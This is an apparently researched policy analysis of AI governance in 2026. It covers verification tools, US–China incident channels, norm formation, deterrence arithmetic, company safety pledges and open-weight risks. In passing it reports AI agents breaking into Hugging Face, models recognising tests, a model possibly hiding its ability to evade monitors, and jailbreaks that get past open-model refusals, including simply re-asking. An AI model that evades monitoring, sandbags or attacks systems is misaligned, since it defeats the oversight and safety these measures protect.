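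Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI system instead of a person to inspect the code. It would work on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. The inspecting state would need to know that its host hadn't tampered with the system, and the host would need to know that the system wasn't leaking secrets. An AI inspector could also be deceived by the code it examined. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible", which seems fair.

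| Tool | What it could prove | What it would miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | A known chip is within a certain distance of a server | What the chip is doing; chips without the feature | Early products |
| Records of chip use | Declared training matches what sampled chips did | Chips missing from the inventory; altered records | Research proposals |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how much power it uses | Secret sites; most of what the software does | Familiar methods, but no agreement between rivals to use them |
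| Privacy-preserving AI inspectors | A site follows agreed limits, without revealing its code | Tampering or deception that neither side has foreseen | Speculative |

None of these tools would show whether a finished model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that neutron readings are physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that all experts would accept. For now, rivals could more easily verify a limit on the size of data centres than a promise not to build a model with a certain ability.

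### Hotlines and incident notices

Confidence-building measures require less of rivals than arms control does. Fujimoto and Benz write that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without the agreed limits or reductions of arms control. They suspect that it is too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. The participants in the February 2026 roundtable reached a similar view.

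The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, which made a test much less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

AI incidents could cause the same kind of confusion. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials might have concluded that the American government was behind it. The United States could have quickly explained that the attack was an accident and told the company how to shut the agents out. But a government that had ordered the attack would have sent the same message. To be convincing, the United States might have had to hand over the agents'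 logs, which could have revealed how the agents worked and which software flaws they had used.

A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular calls about small matters would make it harder to decline one in a crisis, because a refusal would then be unusual.

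### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The clearest commitments came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when both governments published them in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which each announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and sets the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both commitments.

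The texts leave out most of what officials would need in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In talks before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel, so its existence is an achievement for him even without those details.

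Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, a US official, told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's claim, but it states an aim for AI in general and doesn't record a military agreement.

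Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The plan could eventually include AI, but Xinhua uses the phrase to describe relations between the countries as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took different positions on international AI rules the same day.

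| Date | Commitment | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Published by both governments |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Published by both governments |
| November | An action plan for "strategic stability" | Published by China |
| November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks |
| November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |

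An earlier promise was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more, from choosing targets to planning supplies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or approves a list of hundreds with one click.

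Even a precise version would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count warheads, but a programmer could remove a weapon's requirement for human approval within minutes of the inspector leaving. The incident channel is a more promising place to start, because the two governments can improve it without inspecting anything. They could agree on a short list of events to report, beginning with any attack by an AI agent on systems in the other country, and test the channel every month.

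## Norms: how shared expectations form, hold and fail

If American and Chinese officials tested an incident channel every month for several years, each side would come to expect the call and would want an explanation if it didn't come. The monthly test would then be a norm, whether or not any agreement mentioned it.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people who follow a norm believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it too and may penalise them if they don't. Without both beliefs, they would rather not follow it. A group can therefore have a norm that nobody obeys, because each member would follow it if enough others did but expects that they won't.

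A developer that publishes a system card with each new model is following a norm if it does so because its rivals do and because people whose opinion matters to it would object if it stopped. It may also publish for other reasons. If it would carry on after every rival had stopped, publishing is a habit. If it said that it would publish, it has made a promise, which holds whatever its rivals do. A technical standard specifies what the card should contain, and a developer may use one because customers find the results easier to compare. A law lets the state fine developers that don't publish.

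xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and xAI published a card in August. The criticism may not have been the reason, but outsiders would expect a norm to work this way.

### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm. A norm emerges when a few advocates persuade some states to adopt it. It cascades once enough states have joined, because others then want to be seen as respectable. Officials have internalised the norm when they follow it without thinking, and by then it usually appears in laws and professional training.

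Finnemore and Sikkink's examples of a norm cascade include the ban on landmines. By May 1997, about 60 states, a third of the total, supported a ban, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A cascade can therefore reverse, especially among members that face a rival that never joined.

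Safety frameworks for AI spread quickly at first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. With so few frontier developers, a tipping point of one third would be only two or three companies, so which companies are missing matters more than how many have joined. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and every leading AI developer is critical by that definition.

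Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a theory of how good practices spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few candidates mentioned it. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

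Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but points out that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks Anthropic's safety standard is far too low. If so, its rivals could match it and still be unsafe. Amodei's account is an anecdote from an interested party, but believable because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It better explains why companies adopt practices that researchers like and that are easy for the companies to sustain than why a company would hold back if doing so meant losing its lead.

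### When restraint pays

Suppose two developers decide in each round whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of training. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both go ahead, each gets 1. A developer that secretly goes ahead while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets 0. In a single round, each developer does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 1 point each.

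Repetition can change this. Suppose each developer values a point in the next round at d times a point now, where d is between 0 and 1. The other side detects a cheat with probability q, and after a detection both go ahead in every later round. Assume for now that there are no false alarms and that a developer can't infer cheating from its own results.

Cheating gains a developer 2 points in the current round. If the other side catches it, it gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round, and the loss is worth

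2(d + d² + d³ + …) = 2d/(1 − d)

in today's points. Restraint holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, or q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

When d is 0.8, an actor who is caught loses 8 points, so a detection probability of 0.25 is enough. When d is 0.6, the loss is only 3 points, and the probability has to be about 0.67. When d is 0.5, detection must be certain, and when d is lower, even certain detection is not enough.

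Transparency and assurance raise q, the chance that a violation is noticed. Suppose that evaluators working inside a company would notice a secret training run 70% of the time, compared with 20% for outsiders reading its reports. Inside evaluators would restrain a developer whose d, the weight it gives to the future, is 0.8 or 0.6. They wouldn't restrain one whose d is 0.4, because inspection doesn't make a developer care more about the future.

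A developer may discount the future because it is short of money, because its chief executive expects to leave, or because it thinks the game is about to end. If it believes that the first developer to automate AI research will win permanently, and that there is a 50% chance of someone automating it in each round, its d cannot exceed 0.5. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when developers think they are close to a decisive breakthrough, which is also when cheating would do the most damage.

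The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on how much a developer gains from it. If cheating yielded 9 points instead of 5, a developer with a d of 0.8 would need to face a 75% chance of detection. Disapproval inside the company lowers the chance needed. If angry staff would cause a cheating developer to lose 1 point, even when no outsider found out, its gain would fall from 2 points to 1, and a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A norm that a company's own researchers believe in therefore needs less policing.

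False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. If honest behaviour triggers an alarm with probability f in each round, the minimum q becomes (1 − d)/d + 2f. With a d of 0.8 and false alarms in 5% of rounds, the minimum rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and a false alarm would still end cooperation between two honest developers after 20 rounds on average. They could agree to suspend cooperation for a few rounds instead of ending it, but the milder penalty would deter less.

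### What companies did about their promises

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the trained parameters from theft, and share information about risks.

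Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI).

Companies did best where compliance helped their business or took no effort. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly passed automatically. But 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

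A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get one. Other scores may be too generous, since a company could earn a point for one helpful step even if its other actions contradicted that step. Some commitments were also too vague to score reliably. For example, the signatories promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying how.

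Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The gap could arise because companies whose staff meet regularly come to expect more of one another, or because the largest developers have more money and people for such work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

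Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. They suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. By late 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Publishing a framework had become normal among the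 leading developers, but there was no comparable norm for the quality of frameworks.

### A pledge withdrawn and a model delayed

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

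Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. It also provides for risk reports and external reviews, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

The pledge had formally stopped being unilateral in May 2024, when Anthropic and most of its main rivals made a similar promise in Seoul. Anthropic's explanation makes sense only if it did not expect those rivals to keep their promises, which would mean the companies had not formed a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

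The withdrawal also gave others less reason to expect restraint. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. Withdrawing the pledge openly was arguably better than keeping it and ignoring it when it applied. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge, and a pause commitment is useful only if it holds under competition.

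By July, many employees of frontier AI companies were saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them, makes this point and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic delayed the model even though it had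 given up its promise to pause nine months earlier.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep making discoveries during the delay and use them once pretraining begins. Anthropic may still lose sales if the model comes out later, so Amodei could be right that the company is making a substantial sacrifice, even if the delay does little to slow the technology.

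Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that if developers applied such a wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, 14 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and 60 to 90 days by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) instead estimates the delay to superintelligence, at 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

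Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models once AI begins improving itself rapidly, and even six waits would add up to only 84 days. The commitment buys very little time, but it is more useful as practice for a longer wait, because an evaluator inside the company could check compliance by comparing the date a model finished training with the date researchers first used it. Rivals could copy the rule without revealing much, and each could find out whether the others had kept it.

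### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI wants the leading developers to restrain themselves together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed "common limits" on AI development. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought.

The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

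perplexity = e^loss, when loss uses natural logarithms.

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity, which is the model's loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting the next token is on average as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss means better predictions, so a limit would set a minimum loss.

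Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Anthropic announced its delay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a rival can't tell what it would be agreeing to, and nobody can estimate q.

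Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,400 on the same passage. The first divides the passage into 2,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.70. The second divides it into 2,500, so its loss per token is 0.56, and it appears to be far past a limit of 0.68 that the first hasn't reached. Developers could solve this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same private text.

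In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

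A developer could also cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's examples make a convincing case against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with "other measurements". Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A capable model might hide its ability to evade monitors, and two companies could disagree in good faith about how much faster AI has made their researchers. Developers would have to balance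 these two problems, because cheating is harder to detect when a measure is easy to game, and false alarms are more common when it is open to interpretation.

The exchange did produce some cooperation. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, writing that he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. A norm of disclosure might begin this way, but one exchange between two companies is not enough to establish it. Neither company has yet stayed within a limit because the other did.

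### Whom voluntary norms serve

Critics suspect that companies promote voluntary norms to protect themselves from competitors and legislators. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the sale. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of wanting rules that suit itself.

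Leading companies help write the expectations that outsiders then apply to them. The Frontier Model Forum has published reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and its six members had the six highest scores in the White House study. Rich companies can also afford expensive safeguards more easily. A shared limit on capability would less clearly protect the leading company, which would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. But it would protect the leaders as a group if passing the limit required safeguards that no newcomer could afford.

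Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring and banking supervision, because bank supervisors have government penalties behind them. Evidence from two older industries supports his objection. American chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India, but at first it had no outside checks or penalties for members who ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and shows the grades to other chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with real improvements but argues that it relied on the federal regulator's power. The operators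 also knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care about the group's future.

Defenders of voluntary norms reply that lawmakers often turn them into law. The history of safety frameworks supports this, since several companies had published one before any legislature required it, which showed lawmakers what was practical. But the laws made writing a framework mandatory without fixing its contents. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, so Anthropic could drop its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

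Amodei now wants Congress to go further. His proposals include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the new rules would not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points. These proposals suggest that the company is not using voluntary norms only to avoid regulation, though it could still try to weaken a bill in committee after supporting it publicly.

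Voluntary commitments can also reduce the pressure for law by making the problem seem dealt with. The 2023 signatories said they would keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, which set no deadline, and more than three years later there is still no comprehensive federal law. A later agreement could at least set a date by which its signatories would support binding rules.

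## Whether the principles work against actors who stay outside them

Even a comprehensive federal law would fail to constrain some actors. American officials would struggle to fine a Chinese company that gives its models away, a government can exempt its own secret project, and a criminal with a downloaded model would ignore the law. Transparency, assurance and norms therefore have to be useful against actors who refuse to adopt them.

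### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on the three principles runs as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably forecast which actors will cause serious harm, or how.
2. When developers make their conduct visible and let outsiders check it, dangers come to light earlier.
3. When actors share expectations about acceptable conduct, others can recognise a departure and make it costly.
4. The earlier warning or the added cost leads somebody to prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

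If all four premises are true, the principles reduce risk without a forecast. Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion depends on it because a warning can prevent harm only if someone acts on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology weakens premise 1, since slow change is easier to foresee. Models that recognise tests and developers who falsify logs are problems for premise 2. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge counts against premise 3, because the company thought withdrawing was worthwhile even though everyone could see it. The Belfer Center found no documented response to 86% of significant findings, which counts against premise 4.

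Outsiders are a problem for premises 2 and 3 because they can avoid discovery by disclosing nothing, and avoid the consequences of departing from norms by not caring what others expect. Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) takes this objection furthest, arguing that AI governance is "only as good as the worst-governed country, company, or technology". If so, the principles achieve little until everyone has joined.

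### A company that quits its commitments

A company that stops publishing system cards and admitting auditors still leaves a record. Others know roughly what its last documented model could do and what the company had promised, and employees who object to the change can go to a regulator.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires a member to give three months' notice before leaving and to explain its reasons. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and left in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Other states had years of warning and could cite a broken agreement when they imposed sanctions, but they didn't prevent the bomb. California requires less of AI developers, who can weaken their safety frameworks first and publish the change up to 30 days later. Requiring notice before the change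 would at least give regulators time to ask questions.

Outsiders' knowledge of a company that quits also goes out of date. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, so outsiders could be guessing about a former participant's best model within a few months. The threat of losing future cooperation is weakest against a company that expects to win the race outright, and that company may be the most tempted to quit.

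### A developer that releases open weights unchecked

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete, working exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. But the exact rate matters little, because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got around this by asking again.

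Outsiders can at least find out what such a model does. CAISI concluded that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes published it on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Once weights are public, any researcher with enough computing power can study the model, which is more access than most researchers get to Astra.

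Norms may have had some effect on Moonshot. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company says it measured its next model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Even after this reduction, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports, the model was the first with open weights to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. It might have done better without the reduction, but a user with the weights may be able to train the skill back in.

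None of these tests could have stopped a release. Nobody can undo the release of an open model, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models.

### A state running a secret project

A state with a secret project will not publish a system card, and it can order the companies involved to keep quiet. It also has little reason to fear disapproval of a project nobody has seen. In such cases, the principles help mainly by making the rest of the field easier to see.

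In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Their silence was informative because physicists normally published their results. AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing today may just have taken a job at an AI company.

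Audits could narrow the search in a similar way. Suppose a country has 50 data centres large enough for a dangerous project, and trusted auditors account for the chips in 45 of them. Foreign analysts can then concentrate on the other five. But the country would have to admit auditors its rival trusts, and it could still hide the project inside an audited company and classify that part of the building. Intelligence and the hardened infrastructure of Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium are more useful against a secret project than anything developers publish.

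### A lone attacker with a downloaded model

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and until recently this took considerable skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, which cost roughly $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

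This attacker publishes nothing, breaks no promise and works on a computer that no AI company monitors, so the three principles neither detect nor deter the attacker. They can only work earlier, by influencing the developer that releases the model or by helping potential victims learn what to expect. The Firefox experiment did the latter, and it gives Mozilla a reason to ship each fix as soon as it publishes the code, which would help against any attacker.

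### Total effort and the weakest member

Whether one outsider can undo everyone else's work depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed a community's protection was the sum of its members' contributions, so members who contribute more can make up for those who contribute less. Under a weakest-link rule, protection equals the smallest contribution, and extra effort by other members doesn't raise it.

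Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to distinguish protection that depends on total effort from protection that depends on the weakest member. Total effort matters if the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined labour, but the weakest builder determines the outcome if each raises one stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest. In AI, finding flaws in shared software is closer to the total-effort case, because one team's discoveries protect everyone who installs the fix. Keeping a dangerous method secret is a weakest-link problem, because a single leak exposes it.

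Accidents and misuse at separate developers fall somewhere between the two. Suppose ten audited developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, one outsider has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 28%.

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Halve the risk at all ten audited developers | 24% |
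| Eliminate the risk at all ten audited developers | 20% |
| Halve the outsider's risk | 19% |
| Bring the outsider in and cut its risk to 1% | 10% |

Halving the outsider's risk reduces the overall risk slightly more than making ten companies perfectly safe, so Eurasia Group is right that the next effort should go toward the outsider. But its slogan that governance is only as good as its worst member goes too far, because the audited companies' risk still adds eight percentage points here, and the slogan implies it would add nothing.

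With two outsiders at 20% each, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 42%, and with five it reaches 70%. The number of outsiders is likely to grow because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

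An outsider can also weaken the insiders' motives to invest in safety. In Varian's weakest-link model, the member who gains least from protection relative to its cost sets the level of protection for everyone, since extra effort by the others is wasted. An audited company that believed a disaster was coming anyway might likewise cut its safety budget.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic. He argued that a weakest-link rule reduces shirking because each member knows that the others cannot cover for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reported laboratory results that supported him. But in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), groups tried to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was, and this uncertainty did particular damage under the weakest-link rule. AI developers are in a similar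 position, because nobody knows how much care is enough. The models also assume that every member wants the group to succeed, but an attacker wants it to fail.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Defenders of the principles can point out that the example starts after the principles have already removed much of the risk. If each of the ten developers would have had a 5% risk without audits, the audits have cut the chance of a disaster from 52% to 28%. The 5% is invented, but it is just as arbitrary to assume that an audited company would be equally safe without audits.

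The example also assumes that all disasters do equal harm. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index in September were closed and the next four were open. If a disaster at one of the ten leading developers would do ten times as much harm as one at the outsider, those ten account for five-sixths of the expected harm. Halving their risk then cuts the total by about 42%. This is the best argument for starting with the companies that already take part, although it weakens as outsiders catch up.

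A common standard also helps governments justify penalties. If nine of ten developers check before releasing a model whether someone could retrain it for harm, a government can exclude the tenth from public contracts and explain why. When hardly anyone runs that test, the same penalty looks arbitrary or protectionist. Imposing a penalty still takes political will. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban over the summer, as open models were gaining ground, and decided against it.

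Finally, the example assumes that the risks are independent, but the leading closed models have abilities that open ones will probably gain some months later. Evidence from audited developers can therefore serve as a warning and protect against unaudited developers, provided that people have time to use it.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. For each open model, he looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking.

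| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to open weights in November |

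The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests, so Raschka's figure of 93 days could understate how far Kimi trails the frontier. Raschka also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

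For hacking, AISI's July estimate of four to seven months is still a reasonable working figure, so an open model might match Astra as early as January 2027. A few months make a large difference to defenders. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a serious flaw in their networks, and every two months half of those still exposed repair it. After four months 250 are still exposed, and after seven about 88.

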